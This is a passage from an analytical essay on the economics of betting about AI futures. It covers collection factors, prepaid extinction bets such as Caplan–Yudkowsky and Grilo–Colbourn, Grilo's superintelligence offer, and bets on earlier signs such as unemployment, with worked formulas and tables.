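With full collection, a is 1 and the formula gives the usual break-even probability. With a collection factor of 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 are effectively 2 to 1, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. The last column below shows the odds that would bring it back to 20%.

| Collection factor | Break-even at 4 to 1 | Odds that restore a 20% break-even |
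|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 24% | 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 8 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 20 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 80 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | None |

A bettor has to estimate the factor for the world in which they have won, not for the future in general. Ruth might give herself a 90% chance of being alive in that world and, if she is, an 80% chance that Paul pays. She might also expect a dollar to do 70% as much for her there as it does today. Multiplying the three gives a factor of about 0.50, even though none of her estimates assumes a disaster.

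The factor can also be greater than 1. If Ruth would lose her job when the milestone is reached, $400 might do her as much good then as $600 would now. Her collection factor would then be 1.5, and her break-even probability at 4 to 1 would fall to 14%. The bet would work partly as insurance against losing her job.

*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the return on safe savings falls almost to zero, so people will give up nearly a full dollar now to be sure of one later. Many economists would expect interest rates to rise in such a boom, because people who are about to become much richer have less use for an extra dollar later and would save less. The result comes from one model with chosen assumptions, and winnings from a bet are not safe savings, but it is a reason not to assume a low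 collection factor merely because the economy is growing quickly.

Ruth's collection factor also affects whether she and Paul can agree on a bet. At odds of 4 to 1 and her estimate of 35%, a factor of 0.5 cuts her expected gain from $75 to $5. She then needs odds of at least 3.7 to 1 to break even, still below Paul's limit of 9 to 1. With a factor of 0.2, she needs 9.3 to 1, which is more than he will offer.

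Paul might accept 8 to 1 if he shared her reasons. Suppose they both think that money would be half as useful in a world with the robot. Losing $800 in that world would then bother Paul only as much as losing $400 today, so 8 to 1 would seem no worse to him than 4 to 1 did before. But Paul is a skeptic and probably expects a world with kitchen robots to be much like this one, so he would see a request for 8 to 1 as a request for twice as much money.

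A single calculation can also account for both lock-up costs and the risk of not collecting. Vasco Grilo, who regularly bets against predictions of imminent upheaval from AI, once paid a pessimist upfront in return for twice the sum if the world survived. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he estimates that his money could otherwise have grown by 20% over the 3.67 years of the bet, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised repayment (1.20/2).

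### The feast-or-famine bet

Karnofsky's bet with Caplan pays him $5,000 if world output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level by the end of 2044, and costs him $1,000 otherwise. If he were certain to collect in full, b would be 5 and he would break even at a 16.7% chance of winning, but the boom and the collapse need separate collection factors.

Either outcome would be extraordinary. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. If it grew by 3% a year until 2034, it would then have to grow by 11.5% a year for the next decade. Caplan reports that Karnofsky himself reckons his side of the bet would have lost over every previous 20-year period in history.

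The terms make up for this a little. Caplan is the judge, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output crossed one of the thresholds. Caplan has also promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as goods that autonomous AI systems make in outer space for purposes of their own. These terms raise Karnofsky's chance of winning, but they don't make the $5,000 more valuable in a world where he wins.

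Someone in Karnofsky's position might give the boom a 15% chance and the collapse a 10% chance, with collection factors of 0.8 after a boom and 0.2 after a collapse. All four numbers are illustrative, and they leave out for now the chance that one of the parties dies.

| Outcome | Probability | Payment | Expected value, full collection | Collection factor | Expected value, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
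| Boom | 15% | +$5,000 | +$750 | 0.8 | +$600 |
| Collapse | 10% | +$5,000 | +$500 | 0.2 | +$100 |
| Neither | 75% | −$1,000 | −$750 | 1 | −$750 |
| Total | 100% | | +$500 | | −$50 |

The bet loses money after the adjustment, even though a total probability of 25% is well above the 16.7% needed to break even. Most of the difference comes from the collapse, where expected winnings shrink from $500 to $100.

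Someone else might also put the total at 25% but give 20% to the boom and 5% to the collapse. That person expects to gain $100. Someone who gives 5% to the boom and 20% to the collapse expects to lose $350. Someone who thought only the boom was possible would need to give it 20% to break even, while someone who thought only the collapse was possible would need to give it 50%. The bet therefore has no single break-even probability for a person like Karnofsky, who is undecided about whether to expect a boom or a collapse.

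Timing favors Karnofsky because the loser has to pay within three months of an unambiguous result. He could collect long before 2044, whereas Caplan has to wait until the period is over. Suppose the boom in the example came five years before the end, and the winner could earn 4% a year above inflation from then on. The $600 would grow to $730 by the time the same bettor would have had to pay if he had lost, turning the expected loss of $50 into a gain of about $80. In a fast-growing economy, the winner might earn much more than 4%.

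### When death cancels the bet

If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is known, the stakes are void. This clause can keep Karnofsky from collecting the larger payment he is hoping for, but it can also spare him from paying the smaller one.

Let w be the chance that both men are still able to settle if Karnofsky's side wins, and let v be the chance if it loses. With full collection otherwise, his expected gain in thousands of dollars is

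5pw − (1 − p)v,

and he breaks even when p = v/(v + 5w). If w and v are equal, they cancel. The break-even is then 16.7% whether the two men have a 90% chance of lasting the course or a 40% chance, because death removes the same proportion of his wins and his losses.

The clause is neutral only if death is independent of the outcome, but a collapse that halves world output would probably kill many people. If the chance that both men survive is 80% when Karnofsky loses but only 50% when he wins, his break-even probability rises to 24%. A boom could instead improve medicine and raise the chance that both survive. If that chance is 95% when he wins and 80% when he loses, his break-even probability falls to about 14%.

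### A standing offer on superintelligence

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) offers an even-money bet to people who expect very powerful AI soon. The bet depends on a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI. If the question resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, he pays $10,000 within about a month. If it is still unresolved, the other side pays him $10,000 in January 2029. Both sums are in January 2025 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices.

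To meet the definition of superintelligence, an AI system has to perform any task that humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including physical sports, psychotherapy and scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize. It may design other systems to carry out the tasks.

Grilo lists three conditions under which the offer would be neutral for someone who plans to donate the winnings, as he does. That person's median date for superintelligence must be the end of 2028. Each side must be equally likely to pay if it loses. And a donation must do as much good after a win as after a loss.

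One commenter replied that the second condition fails for many of the people Grilo wants to bet with, because they expect superintelligence to be a catastrophe. He simplified the choice to being dead with $10,000 or being alive and having to pay $10,000.

#### Moving the date

Grilo's answer is to move the deadline. At even money, b is 1 and the break-even probability is 1/(1 + a). Someone who sees an 80% chance of being paid after superintelligence arrives needs about a 56% chance of winning, and can get it by choosing a later date. In Grilo's example the person picks a date by which they think superintelligence is 60% likely, and their expected profit is

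0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08

of the stake, or $800. At the original date, with a 50% chance of winning, the same person would expect to lose $1,000.

Grilo suspects that people turn him down because they do not really believe in short timelines. That may be true of some, but a sincere believer with a collection factor of 0.8 would also turn down the original terms. Better odds would help as much as a later date. If Grilo staked $12,500 against $10,000, that believer would break even with the original deadline. If he thinks superintelligence by 2028 is only 5% likely, he could offer up to 19 to 1 without expecting to lose.

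#### What a donation can do afterwards

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Another commenter suggested that donations to AI safety might do more good now than after a win. Grilo replied that donors should already be moving money from years when it does less good to years when it does more, until the difference disappears.

That may deal with the difference between 2025 and 2029, but 2029 could arrive with or without superintelligence, and a donor cannot save money in one case to spend in the other. Someone who thinks safety research has to come before superintelligence would win the bet only when it is too late to fund that research, and would lose money while there is still time to fund it. Their collection factor could be close to zero even if everybody survives and Grilo pays promptly.

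#### The institution has to survive too

The believer also needs Metaculus to announce the result by the end of 2028, because Grilo wins if the question is still open then. One critic of the offer pointed out that the site might close before that, perhaps because of gambling laws, or might remove or reword the question. Superintelligence might also arrive in 2027, work quietly for a few years and be recognized only in 2030. Grilo would have won the bet by then, despite being wrong about the date.

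A missing resolution is worse for the believer than non-payment. If superintelligence arrives and Grilo fails to pay, the believer receives nothing. If it arrives and Metaculus does not resolve the question, the believer has to pay Grilo $10,000. At a 50% chance of superintelligence, a 20% risk of non-payment costs the believer $1,000 in expectation, while a 20% risk of a missing resolution costs $2,000.

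If r is the chance that Metaculus recognizes superintelligence in time, given that it has arrived, the break-even probability becomes

p = 1/[r(1 + ab)].

At even money, with r and a both at 0.8, that is 69%. The person in Grilo's example, who chose a date with a 60% chance of superintelligence, would expect to lose $1,360 instead of gaining $800. A later deadline gives Metaculus more time to recognize what has happened, but it also raises the chance that the site closes before then.

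Grilo has said he would be willing to cancel the bet if the resolution criteria change, unless both sides want to continue. In January 2026 a commenter pointed out that the Metaculus question is about how much time passes between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, so a dispute over when the weaker form arrived could make the result ambiguous even if superintelligence clearly exists. Grilo replied that an ambiguous resolution would be neutral, since no money would change hands.

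Cancellation is neutral only on the same condition as the death clause in Karnofsky's bet. It must be equally likely whichever side is ahead. If superintelligence has not arrived by the deadline, the question will probably still be open, and the believer has to pay. Ambiguity matters mostly when superintelligence has arrived, so it tends to cancel bets that the believer would have won. The parties could reduce both problems by separating the event from its recognition:

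> The bet is on whether an AI system meets Metaculus's January 2025 definition of superintelligence by the end of 2028. If Metaculus has not given a clear answer, [name] will decide. Evidence published up to the end of 2030 counts, and the believer does not have to pay before then.

Under these terms, the believer would no longer lose the bet just because a website had closed or was slow to resolve the question. The extra two years before payment might annoy Grilo, who could ask for interest.

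Rewording the bet doesn't help someone who expects to be dead when it pays out. With a collection factor of 0.1, an even-money bettor needs a date by which they think superintelligence is 91% likely. Someone who sees a 15% chance that it never arrives has no such date. With a factor of zero, no date works for anyone who is less than certain, and Grilo concedes that a sufficiently pessimistic person cannot profit from his offer whatever the deadline. The commenter who had described the choice as dead or out of pocket proposed that Grilo hand over the $10,000 immediately instead.

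## Paying the pessimist first: bets on human extinction

The commenter who wanted Grilo's $10,000 immediately was proposing a prepaid bet. The optimist, who expects humanity to survive to an agreed date, pays at the start. The pessimist, who doubts it, can spend the money before any extinction and repays it with a premium only if people are still alive on that date, so no payment is due after an extinction.

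Paying the pessimist first solves the problem that made even 4,000 to 1 worthless to Ruth. But one side then hands over cash and waits years for a larger sum, as a lender does, so much of the argument about prepaid bets is over whether they are anything more than loans.

### The Apocalypse Bet

Yudkowsky proposed an early version, called the Apocalypse Bet, in August 2007. He wanted people to be able to bet on events such as engineered plagues and runaway AI. Since any of these might stop the winner from collecting, he suggested betting on the date by which the disruption would make the stakes worthless.

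In Yudkowsky's example, one person thinks gold will lose all its value in 2020 and another thinks this won't happen until 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. The first then pays back two ounces a year until 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the first person has received ten ounces and repaid nothing. If it keeps its value until 2030, the second has paid ten ounces and received twenty. Yudkowsky imagined a whole market in such contracts, whose prices would show when traders expected the end.

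The economist Robin Hanson objected that bets like this would only reveal interest rates. An interest rate is the price of having something now instead of later. It depends on how much people prefer to have things early and on whether they expect to have to repay. Hanson thought it would be very hard to separate these two factors.

The gold contract shows why. Each ounce comes back as two ounces ten years later, which is interest of about 7.2% a year. Here are three traders who would all just break even on it:

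| Interest the trader would pay if sure of survival | Chance of an apocalypse within ten years |
|---|---|
| 7.2% | 0% |
| 4% | 26% |
| 2% | 39% |

Someone who sees only the price can't tell which of these traders set it. Yudkowsky first replied that people who had thought about the subject might settle on a different interest rate from everyone else. Hanson answered that traders would think about whatever mattered most to the price, and nobody could make them think about the apocalypse. Yudkowsky eventually conceded and added a note to the proposal crediting Hanson with showing why it wouldn't work. He later wrote that he should simply have said "Oops".

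Hanson's objection concerns what outsiders can learn from a market price. Two people who already know what they disagree about might still both want the contract. Garett Jones, an economist writing at Econlib (2012), called it an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones thought the pessimist's real obstacle was their own trustworthiness rather than the apocalypse. For $1 today, he suggested a repayment after 12 years of $2 if the pessimist can offer collateral and perhaps $4 otherwise, or about 6% and 12% a year. The optimist's expected repayment is the same in both cases if half of all pessimists without collateral default.

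### The 2017 bet

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for consumer prices, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan published the terms in Yudkowsky's wording, which includes a fairly careful definition of ending the world.

An AI outside human control must be diverting most of the resources humanity could have reached in space to ends of little value to people, and there must also be no biological humans left on the Earth's surface. Caplan recalls offering to bet on complete extinction, but says Yudkowsky wanted the bet to allow for survivors in mine shafts.

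Caplan wins if an AI takes over but leaves some people alive on the surface, even though Yudkowsky would have been right about most of what he feared. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world in a specific way. A person who builds an AI and releases it because that seems like a great idea does not count as controlling it.

If the outcome is ambiguous, a third party whom both men accept decides, giving most weight to what has happened to those resources in space. But if there are people on the surface, Caplan wins, however unclear everything else is. The terms also rule out arguing that everyone might be living in a simulation or that an AI might be deceiving them. If people still seem to be walking around and nobody definitely knows of any event involving superhuman AI, the world counts as not having ended.

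If Caplan dies, his heirs can claim the money, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir must pay as long as the inheritance is worth more than $200. These clauses don't guarantee that Caplan collects if he wins. He would win even if only a few thousand people survived on the surface, but an inflation-adjusted $200 would be of little use to them. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

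A reader's comment beneath the post describes an earlier bet with a different structure. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of this is 1%. He could have accepted because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, or because he thinks nobody will build one, so the terms do not show how dangerous he thinks it would be.

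### What the pessimist has to believe

Suppose Paul gives Ruth $1 today and she owes him R dollars, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives for T years. Let p be the probability she assigns to human extinction by then. Her expected repayment is (1 − p)R.

Let r be the real interest rate, after inflation, that she would have to pay on an ordinary loan. If that rate is a fair measure of what early money is worth to her, $1 now is worth as much as (1 + r)^T dollars at the end. She breaks even when

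(1 − p)R = (1 + r)^T, or p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

In the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is about 13. With r at zero, Yudkowsky is $100 ahead if the world ends and $100 behind if it survives, so his break-even probability is 50%. With r at 2%, the $100 he received is worth $129 by 2030. He is then only $71 behind if the world survives, and his break-even falls to 35%. At 5.5%, his break-even is about zero, because the $100 grows to $200 in 13 years, which covers what he owes.

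The formula also gives the largest repayment a pessimist should promise. With r still at 2% over 13 years, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should promise no more than $144 for each $100. At 50% the limit is $259, and at 90% it is $1,294.

Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view on his part, so it does not show that he put extinction by 2030 at 35% or more. He explained in a comment that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he had thought of a joke: using Caplan's winning streak to save the world. The terms required Caplan to mention this purpose when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. Someone who put extinction at only 10% would expect to be about $51 worse off in 2030, a small amount to pay for a joke that got people talking about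 AI risk.

Caplan, on the other side of the bet, needs the chance of being repaid to be at least (1 + r)^T / R, where r is now the return he could earn elsewhere. He thinks extinction is so unlikely that he sees the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. He stands to gain little if he would otherwise have bought shares. At a real return of 5% a year, $100 in shares would grow to $189, so a 6% chance that Yudkowsky fails to pay would cancel Caplan's expected gain over shares.

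### Greg Colbourn's two bets

Seven years later Grilo arranged a much larger prepaid bet with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. Most of Grilo's past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause and wanted to raise more money for it.

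In the spring of 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo will decide in December 2027 who receives it. If he cannot, for instance because he has died, the money goes to the last organization he named. When he signed, that was The Humane League, an animal charity. He would prefer the money to go straight to a charity, because he would lose about 10% to tax if he received it himself. In effect the two men are swapping a donation to one cause now for a larger donation to another later.

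The inflation clause adjusts the debt by US consumer prices, although the debt is in euros. If prices rise by 15% in the United States and 10% in the euro area, Colbourn owes about 5% more than if the clause used euro-area prices.

Money that doubles in 3.67 years earns a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Grilo needs to receive at least 60% of the promised sum, assuming he could otherwise earn 5% a year, the average real return on world shares from 1900 to 2022. He estimates the chance of extinction over the period at less than one in two million, so almost all of the 40% he can afford to lose is an allowance for default.

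Grilo expected to receive 90% of the benefit, or €18,000. He reported the gain as €8,000 of extra donations, subtracting only the original €10,000. But by his own figures the €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 if he had invested it, so the gain from betting is closer to €6,000.

Colbourn made his second bet with Caplan. Caplan (2026) announced it in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. He had paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Doubling the money over those 3.70 years implies a real annual interest rate of about 20.6%.

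Caplan describes these as the terms Yudkowsky accepted in 2017, but Colbourn has less than a third as long to repay the same multiple. With r at 2%, Yudkowsky would have needed to expect a 3.3% risk of extinction each year to break even, while Colbourn needs to expect about 15%, nearly five times as much. Caplan argues that pessimists should be more confident of beating him now than in 2017, because AI has advanced much faster than most people expected.

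The last four columns of this table give the pessimist's break-even probability of extinction for different values of r.

| Bet | Years | Implied real rate | r = 0% | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% | Below 0 |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 20.8% | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | 3.70 | 20.6% | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% |

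"Below 0" means that someone who would have to pay 10% elsewhere should take Caplan's 2017 offer even if they think extinction is impossible.

Colbourn's own estimates put him close to these limits. In the discussion of the 2024 bet, he gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay. He would then roughly break even if getting the money early had no extra value to him. Grilo thought Colbourn would lose slightly, because Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028. With r at 5%, a 50% chance of extinction would put Colbourn about €2,000 ahead.

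### Why not just borrow the money?

The bet could still be a mistake for someone whose probability of extinction is well above the break-even. It is a bad financial deal if one side could do better without it. It can also fail to show what the bettors believe about extinction, if people with quite different views would accept the same terms. An objection that rules out the bet for one of these purposes may barely affect its use for the other.

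In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought it was just a loan, apart from the public debate it might start. *Loans are bets on doom* makes the comparison exact. A pessimist who receives $100 and owes $200 ten years later has the same cash flows as someone with a balloon loan, who pays nothing until the end. The interest rate is 7.18% a year, the same as in Yudkowsky's gold contract.

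If the bet is a loan, the pessimist should compare it with other loans. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that a low-interest loan would be better for him than a bet at any odds, even one that paid him at the start. He said this even though he thought at the time that there was about a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030, after which money would be useless to him. When someone suggested he take $100 in return for $1,000 in 2035, he replied that he had already made such a bet and that it was strictly worse than a loan, which would cost him about $130 to repay.

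His argument works for any probability of extinction. If the world ends, Ruth repays neither a bank nor Paul. If it survives, she owes the bank (1 + r)^T dollars or Paul R dollars. The loan saves her, on average,

(1 − p)[R − (1 + r)^T],

which is positive for every p below 1 as long as the bank is cheaper. With a 13-year loan at a real rate of 3%, she would owe $147 on each $100 instead of $200. She saves $53 if the world survives, whether she thought its chance of surviving was 1% or 99%.

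The break-even formula depends heavily on p because it compares taking the bet with not having the money at all, while Kokotajlo compares the bet with another way of getting the money. A pessimist who can still borrow at a lower rate than the bet's should use p to decide how much to borrow, but not which lender to choose. The formula applies once that cheaper credit has run out. At that point, r has to represent how much the pessimist values having money early, because no bank is offering that rate.

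Grilo replied to this objection that pessimists should do both, borrowing from banks until the next loan would cost as much as the bet and then taking the bet. This is sound advice, but it means that someone who accepts 21% should already have used up every cheaper source of credit.

One critic of the bet suggested that Colbourn borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that he could only borrow against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. He says he can't get bank loans because he has no stable income.

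Over the 3.67 years of the bet, those rates would turn €10,000 into about €14,200 or €16,700. Under the bet, Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation, or some €22,300 if prices rise by 3% a year, so the crypto loan is cheaper even at the higher rate. But the lender could sell his collateral if its price fell sharply, and the lending platform might fail. Grilo had considered using Colbourn's house as collateral, but the terms they agreed on include none, so Colbourn got unsecured credit at a very high price.

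The objection therefore shows that the bet makes no financial sense for anyone who can borrow cheaply. It also makes the bet weaker evidence of what someone believes about AI, because a person with no particular view might pay 21% if no one else would lend to them.

Caplan draws a different conclusion from the comparison with loans. He has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But even a sincere pessimist has reason to hold back. Suppose Ruth will earn the same amount this decade and next, can borrow without interest, and gets equal satisfaction from each equal percentage rise in spending. If she were certain to survive, she would spend the same in both decades. Here is how much more she should spend this decade if she thinks the world may end before the next one:

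| Chance of extinction between the decades | Extra spending this decade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% |

She would have to live on what was left if she turned out to be wrong, and that limits her borrowing. Her bank might limit it further. The lack of massive borrowing is therefore some evidence against people who claim to be 90% sure of doom, but very little against someone who says 10%.

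### Locking the repayment away

An optimist who worries about default may want the pessimist to set the repayment aside at the start. Critics of the Grilo–Colbourn bet, taking up an argument of Yudkowsky's, pointed out that this would leave the pessimist with nothing to gain. Suppose Colbourn has €20,000 of his own and wants PauseAI to have €10,000 immediately. He can donate half his money, or take the bet and lock up all of it. Leaving out inflation and investment returns, these are the results:

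| | Donates his own €10,000 | Takes the bet and locks up €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI receives now | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| He can still spend before 2028 | €10,000 | €0 |
| He has left after settlement, if he spends nothing and the world survives | €10,000 | €0 |

PauseAI gets the same amount either way. He has €10,000 less to spend beforehand if the world ends and is €10,000 poorer if it survives, so no probability of extinction makes the second column better than the first.

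Investment returns can change the result. If Colbourn's money grows by a factor of g after inflation, he ends up with 10,000g euros by donating and 20,000g − 20,000 by betting. These are equal when g is 2, so betting leaves him with more only if his investments more than double. Colbourn expects this, provided the world survives. He said it would take only a tenth of his start-up investments doing spectacularly well, or another large rise in cryptocurrency. If he is right, he profits by borrowing at 21% to stay invested in something that grows faster, whatever he believes about extinction.

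He also told his critics that he plans to keep about half his wealth for use after the next five years, because he thinks he has a roughly even chance of living that long. He would therefore have savings to repay from without a special fund. But he could instead give away some of those savings now and owe nothing. One critic said that if the pessimist couldn't spare €10,000 in 2024, Grilo should worry about whether he would get twice as much back later.

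The best answer is that some wealth is hard to spend early. Start-up shares may be impossible to sell, and a commenter at Econlib noted that people need somewhere to live until the apocalypse, so a mortgage lets them raise money from their house while still living in it. A prepaid bet can similarly raise money for a pessimist who has valuable assets but little cash.

For a pessimist who has to lock up spare cash, this objection means the bet makes no financial sense. Accepting it is then not evidence that the pessimist thinks extinction is likely, because they would lose by it however confident they were. Anyone who accepts such terms must want something other than money, such as publicity.

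### Spending it and failing to pay

The pessimist gains most from a prepaid bet by spending all the money, but the optimist must then rely on the pessimist's future income and honesty for repayment. One of Caplan's readers warned him that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his beliefs. Another thought the biggest uncertainty in the bet was whether both parties, or their estates, would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

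Possible default also changes what the bet says about the pessimist's beliefs. Let d be the chance that Colbourn does not pay if the world survives, and suppose that defaulting costs him nothing. His break-even probability of extinction becomes

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / [(1 − d)R].

With r at 5%, the pessimist's break-even probability of extinction falls from 40% when he is certain to pay to 34% when d is 10%. When d reaches 40%, it is almost zero, and he would want the bet even if he thought the world was safe. Given his 60% threshold, Grilo's expected gain also disappears when d is 40%. An optimist who worries about default can ask for a higher multiple, but a pessimist who does not intend to repay can promise any multiple, so the promise isn't evidence of what he expects.

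Colbourn replied that he values his public reputation more than the sums involved. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 60% and said that, even if it were above 90%, he would reject the attitude behind such a default. He thought people had created the danger from AI by exploiting what belongs to everyone for short-term gain.

A harder version of the worry does not depend on selfishness. Colbourn wanted the €10,000 because he thought it could help to prevent a catastrophe. If the danger still lies ahead in January 2028, the €20,000 he owes might also help to prevent it, and he could decide that this matters more than keeping his promise. Grilo had considered this, but he expects the world to look about as risky then as in 2024, so he sees no reason for Colbourn to be much more worried than when he agreed to pay. Colbourn's own forecast, however, implies that if humanity survives until 2028,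 that year could be more frightening than 2024.

Collateral, escrow or a conditional gift deed can make payment more likely, at some cost to the pessimist. Without them, a high enough multiple can still compensate the optimist for the risk of default, provided the optimist judges the other person well, as Grilo thinks he has. The risk does more damage to the bet's value as evidence, because outsiders have to guess d before they can calculate p.

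### Dying before the world does

A debt can also go unpaid because the pessimist dies of ordinary causes. One reader of the Apocalypse Bet imagined an old hedonist who expects to live only a few more years, doesn't care what happens to his heirs, and would gladly take gold now and promise twice as much later. Another reader expected aging and death to swamp any information about the end of the world, because people know they will die but only speculate that the world will end.

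The bettor's own mortality is a serious problem over 13 years. Suppose Ruth is offered the terms of the 2017 bet at an advanced age, doesn't care what she leaves behind, and thinks extinction impossible. With r at 2%, she should still accept once her chance of dying by 2030 reaches 35%. This equals the break-even probability of extinction for someone otherwise certain to survive, because either event would spare her the repayment. The effect is small for a middle-aged person over less than four years. A 1% chance of death would lower Colbourn's break-even by less than a percentage point.

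In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed binding the pessimist's estate, and both his own bet and the Grilo–Colbourn bet do this. It works for people who want to leave money to somebody, but a hedonist will have spent it all, and under the 2017 terms an heir who inherits less than $200 owes Caplan nothing. The chance of dying first makes the bet more attractive to the pessimist, but it also makes the bet useless as evidence over the horizons Yudkowsky originally had in mind, such as a 50-year-old betting on 2080.

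### Money for prevention, and a public signal

One commenter called the bet a sure loss for Colbourn and asked why anyone would agree to it. Another replied that Colbourn was using the money to try to prevent the catastrophe. He thinks money does far more good for PauseAI now than twice as much would in 2028.

If Colbourn thinks €1 of campaigning now does as much good as €m in 2028, m replaces (1 + r)^T in the formula and his break-even probability becomes 1 − m/R. It is 25% when m is 1.5 and zero when m is 2 or more. He can therefore justify the bet even if he thinks extinction before 2028 is unlikely, as long as he fears it later and thinks early campaigning can prevent it. This is a good reason for him to want cash in 2024, though a cheaper loan would still serve him better. The bet may therefore be better evidence of his faith in PauseAI than of when he expects the world to end. Kokotajlo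 is also worried about AI, but he turns down the same kind of deal because his work isn't limited by a lack of small sums of money. He wants knowledge and help, which he doesn't think he can buy.

Colbourn mainly wanted to show publicly that he would back his view with money, and to challenge people who dismiss the danger to do the same. Caplan and Yudkowsky had already bet $100, so he thought his bet had to be large enough to get noticed. He offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house to pay if necessary. He had hoped for an opponent who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, but Grilo belongs to effective altruism, a movement in which many people already take AI risk seriously.

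The discussion beneath Grilo's post suggests that he did get attention. But one participant objected to people publicly making bets with a negative expected return, presenting them as statements of belief and hoping that publicity for their cause would make up for the loss. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, saying he had an even chance of never having to pay and hoped to earn returns on his investments.

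Even if he did expect to lose, the bet would be good evidence that he cares about the issue, since few people take on a €20,000 debt for a cause they think is nonsense. But it is hard to infer his probability of extinction from the bet. Someone who put extinction by the end of 2027 at only 20%, with r at 5%, would expect to be about €4,000 worse off in 2028, but would still have signed the same agreement if the publicity were worth more than that to them.

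## Bets that pay before the outcome is known

A prepaid bet gives the pessimist money early but leaves a debt that falls due if the world survives. The bettors can instead bet on an earlier event, so that the bet settles while money is still useful. If Ruth thinks AI will wreck the economy in the 2030s, she may never collect on that prediction, but she can collect in 2028 on something she expects to happen first. However, the earlier event is never exactly what she and Paul disagree about.

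Such bets take five main forms:

| Form | What changes hands | When |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier sign, such as high unemployment | A fixed sum | When the figure comes out |
| A policy that makes survival more likely | A fixed sum | When the policy passes or its deadline does |
| A tradable share in a prediction | The resale price | Whenever the holder sells |
| Bonds or company shares | A market gain or loss | Whenever the holder closes the position |
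| Attention, work or shelter | Hours, public credit or a place in a refuge | From the first day, or in the disaster itself |

### Earlier signs

Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, describes a bet he made in May 2025 with Manheim, a forecaster with an outstanding record. If US unemployment averages more than 8% over the months of 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organization of Manheim's choice in January 2028. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one in three. The rate was 4.0% in 2024, so it would have to more than double for him to win.

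Payment comes less than three years after the agreement, early enough for most people who worry about AI. But Manheim said he bet both because he expects AI sooner than Grilo does and because he was pessimistic about US economic policy. He thought the success of AI companies was hiding a stalled economy. If they kept succeeding, AI would probably displace workers, and if they failed, the stock market might crash, so he could win either way.

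A calculation shows how much this loosens the connection with AI. Suppose Ruth and Paul disagree about whether AI will be able to do most office work by early 2027. Ruth puts the chance at 30% and Paul at 2%. They agree that unemployment would then have a 40% chance of averaging over 8% that year, and a 10% chance otherwise, because of an ordinary recession. Ruth's probability of high unemployment is

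0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%,

and Paul's is 10.6%. They are 28 points apart on AI but only 8.4 points apart on unemployment. In general, if the sign has probability h when the AI prediction is true and f when it is false,

gap on the sign = gap on AI × (h − f).

A perfect sign has h at 100% and f at zero, which would let Ruth and Paul bet on the whole gap. Here h − f is 0.3, so they can bet on less than a third of it. Paul could also lose the bet and still be 92% confident that AI can't do the work, because by his numbers reaching 8% would most likely involve a recession.

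Thomas Kwa argued in a comment on the post that h is low for 2027. He said unemployment that high would require AI to replace workers faster than they could find other jobs, even during a boom that AI had created. He did not expect robots to be ready by then, and thought AI companies could afford to keep hiring people. He said 2029 could be different. Grilo then offered him $10,000 against $5,000 on the 2029 average, but Kwa declined because he had no strong view.

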